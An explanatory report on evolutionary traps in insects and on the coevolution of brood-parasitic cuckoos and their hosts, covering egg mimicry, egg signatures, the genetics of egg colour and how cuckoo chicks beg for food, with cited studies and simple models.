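Other accidental traps clearly do work by attraction. In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles in Dongara, Western Australia. The males fly one or two metres above the ground looking for the large, flightless females, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggests that the males were attracted by the colour of the brown glass, together with small bumps that reflected light much as the pits on a beetle's body do. The beetles ignored a wine bottle.

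KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes Gwynne and Rentz's account of a test in which they set out four beer bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed him. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalled finding the remains of many beetles around the more attractive bottles. Gwynne's explanation for such errors is that sperm requires few resources, so an occasional mistake is much less serious for a male than for a female.

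Gwynne and Rentz called the bottles supernormal releasers, meaning that they triggered mating behaviour more strongly than a female would. Their test does not establish this, because it gave the males no female to choose instead, and a male that will mate with a bottle might still prefer a female. Like bats hunting around a street lamp, the ants gained from the beetles' mistake but were not exploiters.

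The evidence for a supernormal stimulus is better in insects that lay their eggs in water. Light reflected from flat water is partly polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly horizontally. Mayflies and many other aquatic insects use this polarisation to find water. Dark, smooth artificial surfaces polarise light in the same way. György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported in 1998 that mayflies were laying eggs on dry asphalt roads, where the eggs could not survive.

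In 2010, Horváth, Kriska and colleagues found that solar panels polarised almost 100% of the light they reflected at the angle where the effect is greatest, compared with about 30–70% for water. Mayflies and several other insects, which use this polarisation as a cue, tried to lay eggs above the panels more often than above less polarising surfaces, including water. Panels with white, non-polarising lines between the cells attracted 10 to 26 times fewer insects. Manufacturers make panels dark and smooth so that they absorb more sunlight, and the strong polarisation is a side effect.

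### What counts as an evolutionary trap

Biologists discuss all these cases as evolutionary traps, but some fit the theory better than others. Robertson and Hutto, writing about habitats, argue that a researcher must show two things: that the animals prefer the worse option, or choose it at least as readily as a better one, and that it is worse by a reasonable measure of survival or reproduction. Solar panels meet both conditions, since aquatic insects prefer them to water and the eggs they lay there die. The beer bottles are a less certain case because, although a male on a bottle wastes time and may be eaten, nobody has measured how many offspring such males lose.

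Lamps are the most familiar example, but they fit these conditions least well. If Fabian and colleagues are right, an insect makes a harmful movement in response to a cue and then cannot leave, rather than choosing the lamp over the dark. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, however, included any decision based on a cue. In 2013 Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih developed the theory further and applied it to animal behaviour in general, including feeding, mating and navigation. Under these broader definitions, a lamp is a trap if steering counts as a decision.

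The theory also explains why preferring a poor place can do more damage than settling at random. Random settlement puts only some animals there, but a preference fills the poor place while good ones stay empty. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman warn that a population can die out if a trap reduces it below a critical size before it adapts. It is more likely to adapt in time if some individuals already respond less to the cue and those individuals leave more offspring.

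### How precise these traps are

A lamp is a low-fidelity imitation of the night sky. The sky is large, dim and overhead, while the lamp may be a small bright point at the height of a bush. They share only the property that matters to the reflex, which is being the brightest thing in view. Specificity is also low, as the ten orders of insects in Costa Rica suggest. In the laboratory, a lamp even disturbed dragonflies that fly by day and that people don't usually find around lights at night.

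The success rate depends on what counts as an encounter. Nearly every recording beside a downward-pointing ultraviolet bulb included at least one of the unusual flight patterns. But the researchers had pointed their cameras at the lamp, so they did not film insects that passed farther away. When Degen and colleagues released moths 85 metres from the nearest streetlight, only 4% flew to one. A lamp may therefore be very effective at short range but affect few of the insects in the surrounding area.

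The beer bottle attracted a narrower group of insects. Gwynne and Rentz describe males of one species, which presumably responded because the glass happened to match several features of their females. An accidental stimulus can thus be specific if it resembles a mate, since mates look different in each species, whereas the direction of the sky is the same for every insect. A later section discusses what determines an exploit's precision, including the role of feedback.

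Changing the geometry of lamps and solar panels can make them less harmful to insects. An ultraviolet tube that trapped insects did little harm when it lit a sheet above them, and white lines made solar panels much less attractive even though the dark cells between the lines were unchanged. Neither lamps nor panels will evolve to counter these changes.

### City moths that fly less

However, insects can evolve in response to lamps. The University of Basel's *City Moths Avoid the Light* (2016) puts the death rate of urban insects at up to 40 to 100 times that of rural ones, though it does not say how researchers measured this. If lamps cause even a small share of these deaths, city moths that are less likely to fly to light should leave more descendants.

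Altermatt and Ebert (2016), in *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations exposed to long-term urban light pollution*, tested whether spindle ermine moths, a small European species, were less drawn to light if they came from brightly lit places. They collected young caterpillars from brightly lit and dark places in Switzerland and France and reared them under the same conditions. They then released almost 1,050 adult moths at one end of a cage nearly six metres long, with a light trap at the other end, and counted the moths in the trap eight hours later. Moths from the lit populations had a 30% weaker response to the light than those from the dark populations.

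Since the moths grew up in the same laboratory, the difference is unlikely to come from what they experienced as adults. It may be genetic, but early conditions in the wild could also have affected the moths, because they hatched and began to grow there and their mothers had lived there. A stronger test would rear two generations in the laboratory and compare the second. The number of populations also limits the evidence, because moths from the same place are not independent examples of evolution. Altermatt and Ebert's abstract reports ten populations, and a later paper reports eleven.

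Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, later measured 680 of the original moths, which Altermatt and Ebert had kept in a freezer. Urban males had wings about 4% smaller in area than rural males, and urban females about 2% smaller, although the evidence for females was weaker. Moths with smaller wings, particularly females, were also less likely to have entered the trap. Van de Schoot and colleagues interpret this as evidence that urban moths fly less, which suggests that they may not be any better at telling a lamp from the sky.

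Flying less would protect a moth without correcting its proxy. A moth that stays on its bush meets fewer lamps, but when it meets one it may still tilt its back towards the light as its ancestors did. It also has less chance each night of finding a mate or a new host plant, because it has to fly to find them. Selection may instead have favoured smaller wings because spindle ermine caterpillars eat only spindle trees, and a moth that leaves one tree in a city may not find another. The urban moths may also perceive the lamp less well, but nobody has yet measured their eyes.

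If this is evolution, only the moths are evolving. Councils replace streetlights to save electricity or light the road better, though the change may also help or harm moths.

### Light traps that somebody improves

A collector's light trap can use the same lamp as a council's street light, but the collector benefits when insects fly into the trap and can change its design to catch more. Together, the collector and the trap are therefore an exploiter in this report's sense, even if the first version was just a lamp that happened to attract moths.

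Pest researchers now run this kind of search deliberately. *Programmable LED Array for Evaluating Artificial Light Sources to Improve Insect Trapping* (2025) describes tests on the Asian citrus psyllid, a small insect that feeds on citrus trees. In dark cages, psyllids preferred lit traps to unlit ones, strongly when the light was ultraviolet and less strongly when it was blue, yellow or amber. *Attractiveness of Green Stink Bugs Nezara spp. to Ultraviolet-Based Multichromatic Light Traps* (2026) reports that ultraviolet and blue light together attracted more stink bugs in the field than ultraviolet alone, although blue alone was a poor lure. Adding orange or red to the ultraviolet did not help. A trap designer can keep the blue and drop the red, and if the bugs later evolve to ignore that combination, the designer will see the catch fall and can try another.

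## Egg forgery by cuckoos and egg signatures in their hosts

Natural selection has improved cuckoo eggs much as pest researchers improve a light trap by keeping the colours that catch more insects, except that the cuckoo's hosts evolve in response. A common cuckoo chick leaves its host with no surviving young, but a warbler that throws out the cuckoo's egg can still raise its own brood. Whether the host accepts the egg matters a great deal, because hosts that inspect eggs closely may not inspect chicks at all. AFP's *Green eggs and scam* (2022) quotes the zoologist Claire Spottiswoode on African prinias, small warblers that spear forged eggs and throw them out but will raise a parasitic chick that looks nothing like their own.

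### How the cycle works

In a bird species that no parasite has ever used, every egg in a female's nest is her own. An egg's presence in the nest is therefore a reliable proxy for its being hers, and she would gain nothing by checking. Once cuckoos begin to lay in the species' nests, the proxy fails in some of them. Females that happen to remove odd-looking eggs then leave more offspring than females that accept every egg, so rejection spreads.

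Rejection by hosts favours cuckoo eggs that look more like the host's, and eventually the average cuckoo egg may look like the average host egg. A host can then no longer protect itself by rejecting eggs that are unusual for its species, but it can still gain if its own eggs differ from its neighbours'. *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia* describes how hosts may then evolve eggs that are more alike within a clutch and more different between females. The result is an egg signature, an appearance that is constant within one female's clutches but differs between females. A foreign egg that would look normal in one nest may therefore stand out in another.

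Parasites can respond by becoming as varied as their hosts, but this helps them less than it might seem. Suppose that hosts lay several distinct types of egg and reject every egg of another type, and that parasites lay in nests at random. Let h_i be the share of hosts with eggs of type i, and p_i the share of parasites with eggs of that type. The share of parasitic eggs that hosts accept is

A = h_1p_1 + h_2p_2 + ... + h_np_n.

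If 70% of hosts lay blue eggs and 30% lay white ones, a parasite that lays blue eggs succeeds in 70% of nests and one that lays white eggs succeeds in 30%. Blue eggs spread among the parasites, so blue-egged hosts lose more broods than white-egged hosts. White eggs then spread among the hosts, and parasites with white eggs begin to do better. If the hosts' n types become equally common, A equals 1/n whatever mixture of eggs the parasites lay. Two types of host egg would then protect half the nests, and six types would protect five in six.

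Real populations need not settle at this point. According to *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching*, different mathematical models predict that the two species' average eggs will match, stay different, or follow each other in cycles, or that a stable mixture of types will form. The result depends on how the birds inherit egg colour and on whether other pressures, such as camouflage, limit how the eggs can look.

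### Cuckoo races and the dunnock

The common cuckoo has used more than 100 host species, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *Cuckoos* (2025), and no single type of egg could resemble those of every host. The species contains host-specific races called gentes (singular "gens"). Each gens consists of females that lay one type of egg and mostly use hosts with eggs of that type. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* reports about 16 egg types in Europe, some of which match the host's eggs almost perfectly.

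In mainland South Korea, cuckoos mainly parasitize the vinous-throated parrotbill and lay blue eggs like the parrotbill's. On Jeju Island, where parrotbills do not breed, cuckoos mainly parasitize the meadow bunting and lay whitish eggs like the bunting's. *Ecological Context Constrains Host‐Associated Genetic Structure in the Common Cuckoo* reports that the two populations also belong to different maternal lines.

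Other races are less distinct. Cuckoos that use two species of reed warbler living in the same area lay eggs that vary continuously, with no separate type for each host. *Host Exploitation by Cuckoos in China* found that cuckoo species with more hosts also had more egg types, and that the common cuckoo had the most, with ten. But biologists have studied some cuckoos much more than others, and a well-studied species will tend to have more recorded hosts and egg types.

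The dunnock, a small brown European bird, lays plain blue eggs. Nick Davies and Michael Brooke reported in 1989 that dunnocks accept eggs quite unlike their own, and that the cuckoos that parasitise them lay eggs that don't resemble a dunnock's. Other common cuckoos lay blue eggs, so the species can make the colour. The females that parasitise dunnocks may never have acquired the necessary mutation, but they would gain little from it because dunnocks already accept their eggs.

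Dunnocks may accept cuckoo eggs because cuckoos began parasitizing them too recently for rejection to evolve, or because cuckoos parasitize them too rarely for it to spread. Comparing hosts cannot show which explanation is right, or prove that cuckoo eggs match dunnock eggs poorly because dunnocks accept them. The comparison does suggest that parasitizing a host is not enough to make a parasite's eggs match the host's.

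### The African cuckoo and the fork-tailed drongo

At the other extreme, the African cuckoo specialises on the fork-tailed drongo, a glossy black bird. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. African cuckoo eggs cover the same range. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied both species in southern Zambia for *When perfection isn't enough*, and sometimes overlooked a cuckoo egg themselves until it hatched.

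They first measured the background colour of 21 cuckoo eggs and 171 drongo eggs and calculated how these colours would look to a drongo. Nobody had measured a drongo's colour receptors in enough detail, so they used those of the peafowl, which has the same general type of colour vision. The average cuckoo egg differed from the average drongo egg by 0.12 JND in hue and 0.56 JND in luminance (roughly, how light or dark it looks). Both values are below 1, so a drongo should be unable to tell these two average colours apart.

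The markings matched nearly as well. They covered more of the surface on cuckoo eggs on average, probably because more of those eggs were blotched, but Lund and colleagues found no significant difference in the contrast, number or size of the markings. They also used the measurements to classify each egg statistically as cuckoo or drongo. The classification was correct for 65.0% of cuckoo eggs and 67.1% of drongo eggs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

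To find out which eggs drongos reject, the researchers replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with an egg from another drongo. They used drongo eggs as stand-ins for cuckoo eggs because the two are so similar, and where possible they chose eggs that resembled those already in the nest. The drongos still rejected 76 of the 114 within four days. In six nests, a drongo's own egg disappeared, either instead of the experimental egg or along with it.

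No single feature explained these decisions well. The best predictor was the overall distance between the foreign egg and the host's egg, which the researchers calculated from five measurements of the markings. If the differences in the five measurements are d_1 to d_5, that distance is

D = √(d_1² + d_2² + d_3² + d_4² + d_5²).

One large difference or several small ones can make a foreign egg a poor match for the host's. A fixed rule such as "reject eggs with large blotches" would not work for drongos, since some drongos lay blotched eggs. Each bird has to compare the foreign egg with its own. Adding colour to the model did not improve its predictions, perhaps because the researchers had chosen many of the eggs to look similar.

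Lund and colleagues then used the fitted model to estimate how often drongos would reject real cuckoo eggs. They paired a random cuckoo egg with a random drongo egg 1,000 times and converted the distance between the eggs in each pair into a probability of rejection. The average predicted rejection rate was 93.7%. It fell to 35.9% when they replaced all the eggs of each species with a single average egg.

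These results are compatible with the tiny differences in JND because two populations can have the same average while their members vary widely. A drongo compares one cuckoo egg with its own, and these will seldom match exactly even if the average eggs of the two species do.

The 93.7% is a prediction based on only 28 cuckoo eggs, and the distance between eggs explained only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. Lund and colleagues warn against relying on the exact figure, but they consider the contrast with 35.9% robust because both estimates use the same cuckoo eggs.

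The researchers also found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of 196 drongo nests, which is a reason for caution about the model's estimate that drongos accept only 6.3% of cuckoo eggs. If that estimate is right and drongos had already accepted all the eggs found, cuckoos must have laid about 2.7 eggs for every nest in the area. The researchers more likely found many eggs before the drongos had rejected them, but the true rejection rate may also be lower than the model suggests.

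The estimated number of young cuckoos raises a similar doubt. If a female lays 20 eggs a year, drongos will accept about 1.26 of them, and only a fifth of drongo nests produce fledglings. She would raise about one fledgling every four years, or two in a lifetime of eight or nine years. For the population to stay stable, each female must produce two offspring that survive to breed, so two fledglings would be enough only if almost none died after leaving the nest. Yet the African cuckoo remains fairly common. Lund and colleagues suggest that cuckoos may be moving into the area from places where drongos defend themselves less well.

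### Why a better likeness would hardly help

The cuckoo finch, another African parasite, is a less accurate forger. Lund and colleagues used a similar statistical procedure to tell its eggs from those of one of its hosts, the tawny-flanked prinia, and correctly identified 87.2% of cuckoo finch eggs and 72.7% of prinia eggs. Yet the cuckoo finch seems to get a larger share of its eggs accepted than the African cuckoo does. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated that prinias accept 34.7% of cuckoo finch eggs, more than five times the estimated rate at which drongos accept African cuckoo eggs. Both estimates come from models of rejection, and the methods differ somewhat, but the gap is large.

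The better mimic thus has the lower success rate. The hosts' rejection of each other's eggs helps explain why. Lund and colleagues estimated that drongos would have accepted only about 10 of the 114 experimental eggs from other drongo nests, or 9%, if the eggs had been chosen at random. Cuckoo eggs do almost as well, at 6.3%. Dixit and colleagues found an even closer match in the zitting cisticola, another host of the cuckoo finch, which should accept 15.4% of eggs from other members of its species and 15.2% of cuckoo finch eggs.

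These parasites therefore have little left to gain by laying eggs that look more like the host species' eggs. Even a perfect copy of one host's egg would usually end up in the nest of a host with different eggs. To do much better, a female would have to match the eggs in the particular nest she lays in.

### Egg signatures as information

A signature with several features is much harder to match than one with a single feature, provided the features vary independently. In an invented example, a forgery has a 50% chance of matching the host's egg on each feature, and the host rejects any egg with a mismatch. If the features are independent, the chance of matching on all n of them is 0.5^n. If they are correlated, an egg that matches on one feature will probably match on the next. The last column assumes that an egg that has matched on every feature so far has a 90% chance of matching on the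 next one.

| Features the host checks | Forgeries accepted if features are independent | Forgeries accepted if features are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 45% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 33% |

Five independent features stop about 97% of forgeries, while five correlated ones stop only about two-thirds. A host species could therefore make its eggs much harder to forge by combining existing features less predictably, without producing any new colours or larger spots.

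Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures with elevated information content*, tested whether parasitised species have evolved more informative egg signatures. They measured museum eggs of 22 African warbler and weaver species from southern Zambia. Cuckoo finches or diederik cuckoos parasitise 12 of these species there, and neither parasite was known to use the other ten. For each egg, the researchers recorded nine traits: its luminance, three measures of how its colour stimulates a bird's eye, and five measures of its markings.

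They summarised the variation in each species as entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If every female laid identical eggs, knowing what an egg looked like would give no clue to who had laid it. The more unpredictable the eggs are across the population, the more their appearance can reveal about the mother. For traits that follow a joint normal distribution, entropy has the form

H = constant + (ln σ_1 + ln σ_2 + ... + ln σ_n) + ½ ln(det R),

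where σ_i is the standard deviation of trait i and det R is the determinant of the table of correlations between the traits. The middle term increases when individual traits vary more. The last term is zero if the traits are uncorrelated, and negative otherwise. With two traits whose correlation is r, det R is 1 − r². A correlation of 0.9 then lowers the entropy by 0.83, as much as reducing the standard deviation of one trait by 56%.

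Entropy was 1.04 higher (standard error 0.31) in parasitised species, on the researchers' rescaled measure. Caves and colleagues attribute this mainly to weaker correlations between traits, for which they had stronger evidence than for greater variation in individual traits. When they changed which species counted as parasitised, the evidence on correlations held up, while the evidence on variation weakened. But greater variation contributed more to the difference in entropy (0.63) than weaker correlations did (0.40). The safest reading is that parasitised species clearly combine their traits less predictably, and probably also vary more in each trait.

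Comparing living species cannot show that parasites caused the difference, but Caves and colleagues mention a case that comes closer. After two populations of village weavers escaped brood parasitism, the variety of their eggs declined in less than 200 years. Such a rapid decline would have no obvious explanation if egg signatures had some other use.

### Two kinds of mistake

Checking more features also makes a female more likely to reject her own eggs by mistake, because they are never quite identical. If she wrongly rejected 2% of her eggs on each check, five independent checks would lead her to reject almost 10%. A stricter host should therefore accept fewer parasitic eggs but throw out more of its own.

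Zitting cisticolas seem to avoid much of this trade-off. Their eggs are blue or white, with pale or dark markings that are either small speckles or large blotches. Dixit and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 90 nests with another zitting cisticola's egg. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 foreign eggs that differed from their own in at least one of these three traits, and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched in all three. A host rejected one of its own eggs only once.

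Distinct categories make this possible because a female's eggs all fall clearly within one of them, so she can ignore small differences without accepting eggs of another type. If n types are equally common, a parasitic egg matches the host's with probability 1/n. Three features with two forms each would give eight types, but no zitting cisticola lays eggs with dark blotches, so there are only six. This correlation between the darkness and size of markings raises the chance of a match from one in eight to about one in six, close to the 15.2% the researchers estimated for real cuckoo finch eggs.

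In the three other host species in the study, some or all egg features varied continuously, and the researchers' models estimated that these species made more mistakes of both kinds. Four species are too few to show that the categories explain the difference. Dixit and colleagues also point out that selection may not preserve the categories even if they help. When parasites copy the existing types, a female whose eggs fall between those types may be safest, and her descendants would fill the gap.

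### Complex patterns and Weber's law

An intricate egg might protect a host because it is hard to copy, like an intricate banknote. To test this, Dixit, Apostol and colleagues (2022, *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law*) gave tawny-flanked prinias foreign prinia eggs that closely matched their own in colour and simple markings. In the 119 nests they analysed, the birds rejected 19 eggs. The researchers then built a complexity score from six properties, including the number of markings and how irregularly they were placed, and weighted the properties so that differences in the score best predicted the rejections.

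Because a score tuned in this way will always fit the data used to tune it, the researchers also tested it on experiments from 2007 to 2009, where it again predicted rejection. They then asked whether prinias respond to the absolute or relative difference in complexity between two eggs. Under Weber's law, which applies to many senses, the smallest difference an animal can notice is proportional to the size of what it is comparing. A one-spot difference is therefore easy to notice between eggs with five and six spots but hard to notice between eggs with 50 and 51.

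Let a be the complexity of the foreign egg and b the average complexity of the host's own eggs. The researchers compared models in which rejection depended on

|a − b| / b^k.

If k is 0, only the absolute difference matters, and if k is 1, the birds follow Weber's law. The best fit was k = 1.127, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.402 to 1.88. The interval excludes 0 and includes 1, but it is too wide to establish Weber's law exactly.

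By Weber's law, laying simpler eggs should make a forgery easier for hosts to notice, but only if the parasite's eggs are at least as complex as the host's. Cuckoo finch eggs are simpler than prinia eggs, so simpler prinia eggs would be more like the parasite's. Greater complexity should therefore help prinias for now, but selection could reverse if cuckoo finch eggs become as complex as prinia eggs.

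The complexity of an egg's markings has only a small effect on whether prinias reject it. At the typical difference in complexity between a prinia egg and a cuckoo finch egg, complexity alone would lead to rejection only about 16% of the time. Colour and simpler features of the markings explain more of the prinias' behaviour.

### Do cuckoos choose matching nests?

A parasite could defeat a signature by laying only in nests where the eggs look like its own. With six types of host egg, a female that always found a match would succeed in nearly every nest she used, instead of one in six. She would have to know what her own eggs look like, inspect the eggs in several nests, and remember which nest had the matching eggs.

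Antonov, Stokke and colleagues (2012), in *Are Cuckoos Maximizing Egg Mimicry by Selecting Host Individuals with Better Matching Egg Phenotypes?*, tested whether common cuckoos in Bulgaria choose marsh warbler nests whose eggs resemble their own. They paired each of 22 parasitised nests with the nearest unparasitised nest, on average 61 metres away, where the warblers had laid at about the same time. They compared the cuckoo's egg with the warbler eggs in both nests. If cuckoos were choosing by appearance, the match should have been better in the parasitised nest.

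The cuckoo's egg did not clearly match the warblers' eggs better in the chosen nest than in the neighbouring nest on any measure. Its background colour differed from theirs by an average of 3.26 JND in the chosen nest and 3.05 JND in the neighbouring nest. The luminance match was closer in the chosen nest (2.90 JND, compared with 4.63 JND), but the results varied so much that this could easily be chance. A sample of 22 pairs is better for ruling out a strong preference than a weak one.

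Two earlier studies of other warblers had found that cuckoo eggs matched parasitised clutches better than unparasitised ones in some aspects of colour. Antonov and colleagues do not dismiss those results, but they note that neither study checked whether the unparasitised nests had been equally available to cuckoos. Also, if warblers throw out the worst-matched cuckoo eggs before a researcher arrives, the cuckoos will seem to have chosen matching nests even if they laid at random. The Bulgarian team reduced this problem by finding the nests before or during egg-laying and visiting them daily.

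Choosing nests with matching eggs would help parasites most where hosts have strong egg signatures, but there is no evidence that they do so there either. Caves and colleagues describe cuckoo finches and diederik cuckoos as laying haphazardly among the nests of their host species, so their eggs often don't match the host's.

### When the direction of a difference matters

In the examples so far, hosts were more likely to reject an egg the more it differed from their own, in any direction. Hanley, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration*, found that some birds do not follow this rule. They put a painted, unspotted egg into each of 82 European blackbird nests and 52 American robin nests. Some eggs had colours from the natural range of birds' eggs, blue-green to brown, and others from an artificial range, green to purple.

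Robins rejected an estimated 78% of eggs that were browner than their own but fewer than 1% of eggs that were more blue-green. Blackbirds rejected about 87% of the browner eggs and 66% of the more blue-green ones. A blue-green egg could therefore differ more in colour from the host's own eggs than a brown egg did and still be less likely to be rejected. How green or purple an egg was did not predict whether either species rejected it.

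This makes sense for robins because their parasite, the brown-headed cowbird, lays eggs about 4 JND browner than a robin's, so past selection would have favoured robins that rejected brown eggs. No parasite gave robins a similar reason to reject eggs that were too blue. Staddon's account of giant eggs is similar, in that birds never lost offspring by preferring eggs that were too large. Because a host may ignore even obvious differences in one direction, a low rejection rate need not mean that a forgery closely resembles the host's egg.

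The explanation fits blackbirds less well, because cuckoos did not parasitise the town population that Hanley and colleagues studied. Not all birds share the aversion to brown. *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China* lists several species that are less likely to reject brown or reddish eggs, and reports that azure-winged magpies reject red and blue eggs about equally often. A one-sided rule would also work poorly for a drongo, because African cuckoo eggs may differ from its own in any direction.

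### What the genetics of egg colour allows

Almost a century ago, biologists suggested that common cuckoo daughters inherit egg colour only from their mothers. This would let cuckoo races interbreed and still lay eggs that match their hosts' eggs. If fathers also passed on genes for egg colour, the daughters of a female that lays blue eggs and a male whose mother laid white ones might lay eggs that match neither host. Genes on the W chromosome would pass only from mother to daughter, because female birds have one Z and one W sex chromosome and males have two Zs.

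*Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs* gave the first clear evidence that female common cuckoos inherit blue egg colour from their mothers. Females that lay blue eggs belong to a maternal line about 2.6 million years old, but the DNA they inherit from both parents is indistinguishable from that of other common cuckoos. The blue-egg line seems to have begun in Asia and spread west as its females mated with European males.

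Merondun, Fossøy and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic architecture of egg mimicry and its consequences for speciation in parasitic cuckoos*, later compared the genomes of 298 common cuckoos and 50 oriental cuckoos, which between them laid 15 types of egg. Background colour depended mainly on DNA from the mother, while genes from both parents contributed more to the markings. A common cuckoo should therefore lay eggs with the same background colour as her mother's, but their markings may also depend on her father. In the oriental cuckoos, whose eggs all had a whitish-green background and differed only in their markings, the researchers found no sign of inheritance through the mother alone, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence.

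In *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host-parasite coevolutionary arms race* (2022), Spottiswoode and colleagues showed that female cuckoo finches also inherit their host-specific egg mimicry from their mothers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Scientists crack egg forging evolutionary puzzle*, this has allowed separate lines of females within the species to specialise on different hosts.

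Maternal inheritance keeps a successful forgery intact, but it also makes new forgeries harder to produce. Most chromosomes exchange segments with a partner, which brings together genes from different ancestors, but the W chromosome largely does not. Suppose one line of females lays plain blue eggs and another lays blotched white ones, and that color and markings depend entirely on the W chromosome. No mating can then produce a daughter that lays blotched blue eggs, so a line can acquire that combination only through new mutations.

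Prinias inherit egg appearance from both parents, so they can produce new combinations in every generation. Dixit and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why cuckoo finch eggs are still simpler than prinia eggs. Another possibility is that cuckoo finches have had less time to evolve complex patterns, because their closest relatives lay plain white eggs while the prinia's closest relatives already lay patterned ones.

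However, genes can occasionally move onto the W chromosome from elsewhere. Merondun and colleagues found that this happened long ago in cuckoos to a gene they tentatively link to eggshell pigment. Such a move gives a maternal line new genetic material without the risk that a father's genes will spoil the match with host eggs, but it is far rarer than the reshuffling that happens whenever two prinias breed.

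## How parasitic chicks get themselves fed

A reed warbler may throw out a cuckoo egg with slightly wrong markings, yet feed a cuckoo chick that is several times its own size and looks nothing like a young warbler. A common cuckoo chick is also alone in the nest, because it pushes out the warbler's eggs or young soon after hatching. The parents' failure to reject the chick explains only part of its success. They normally bring a lone chick one chick's share of food, and a cuckoo needs far more than a single young warbler does.

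### Why learning to recognise chicks may not pay

Lotem (1993), in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, argued that the way hosts learn explains why they reject cuckoo eggs but accept cuckoo chicks. A female that learned what her young look like from her first brood would later reject chicks that look different. If a cuckoo took over her first nest, she would see only the cuckoo chick and would reject her own chicks in later years, an error Lotem calls misimprinting. Learning to recognise eggs is safer because a parasitised clutch usually still contains some of the female's own eggs.

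A simplified calculation shows how misimprinting can outweigh the benefit of learning. Let p be the probability that a nest ends up with a cuckoo chick, B the value to a female of raising her own brood, and s the value of what she saves by abandoning a cuckoo chick, such as time to nest again. Compare a female that learns from her first brood with one that accepts every chick. The learner gains s in a later nest if her first brood was her own and the later nest holds a cuckoo, which has probability (1 − p)p. She loses B if her first chick was a cuckoo and the later nest holds her own young, which has probability p(1 − p). Her average gain per later nest is

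p(1 − p)s − p(1 − p)B = p(1 − p)(s − B).

Learning therefore benefits a female only if s is greater than B, however common cuckoos are. By the time she could reject a cuckoo chick, the chick has already destroyed her brood. The most she can save is the chance to breed again, which will usually be worth less than a brood.

The result changes if the parasite grows up beside the host's young. A first-time mother also sees her own chicks and can learn to accept them, so she doesn't reject her later broods. Lotem notes that most known cases of hosts rejecting chicks come from species whose parasites share the nest with the host's young.

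Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, argues that the misimprinting model fits fewer hosts than biologists had assumed. The model applies only if hosts learn recognition, so that a first-time breeder cannot reject a parasite, but in many species first-year birds already reject foreign eggs. A female that inherited an aversion to cuckoo-like chicks would not risk misimprinting.

Grim prefers an explanation he calls the rarer enemy effect. If cuckoos lay in 20% of nests and hosts remove 90% of those eggs, only 2% of nests will contain a cuckoo chick. The better hosts are at rejecting eggs, the less they gain from inspecting chicks. This predicts that chick rejection will evolve mainly in hosts that accept cuckoo eggs.

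Gerygones, small warblers of the Australian region, fit that prediction. They accept the dark eggs of bronze-cuckoos, which are hard to see inside the gerygones' domed nests, but some throw out the live cuckoo chick. Grim describes two studies that recorded this on video. In one, the parents made no mistakes, though the sample was small, and they acted soon enough to save their own brood. In the other, they often threw out their own chicks as well.

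Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003), in *Nestling discrimination without recognition*, reported that reed warblers deserted about 15% of cuckoo chicks, and suggested that the parents could do so without recognising the chick as foreign. For example, a parent that stopped feeding after a certain time would abandon mostly cuckoos, because a cuckoo needs feeding for longer than a warbler brood. This rule doesn't require parents to learn from their first brood, so it avoids the problem in Lotem's model.

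### How one cuckoo gets a brood's food

Reed warblers bring food to a single cuckoo chick about as often as to four of their own chicks. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*, first tested whether the cuckoo's size was enough to explain this. They replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed it much less often than they fed a cuckoo, and about as often as they fed a single warbler chick.

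The cuckoo chick's calls mattered more. Each note resembles a warbler chick's, but a cuckoo chick makes about 5.6 a second, compared with about 0.3 for a single warbler chick and 3.6 for a whole brood. Blackbird and thrush chicks call only about once a second. When the researchers played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside a lone blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed the chick as often as they would have fed a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect.

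The researchers also checked that the loudspeaker itself did not cause the extra feeding. When they played calls beside natural warbler broods, the calls of a single warbler chick did not increase feeding, but those of a cuckoo or a brood did.

Kilner, Noble and Davies later found, in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (1999), that reed warblers adjust their feeding to both the chicks' calls and the display of their open mouths, or gapes. Together, these signals reflect the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. A single cuckoo chick displays less gape than a brood of reed warblers, but it makes up for this with exaggerated calling.

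This table illustrates the effect with a crude sum. It uses the measured call rates, but the gape areas are invented, and so is the rule that parents respond to the total of the two columns.

| Chicks in the nest | Gape area (one warbler chick = 1) | Calls per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reed warbler | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Four reed warblers | 4 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| One blackbird | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
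| One cuckoo | 2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

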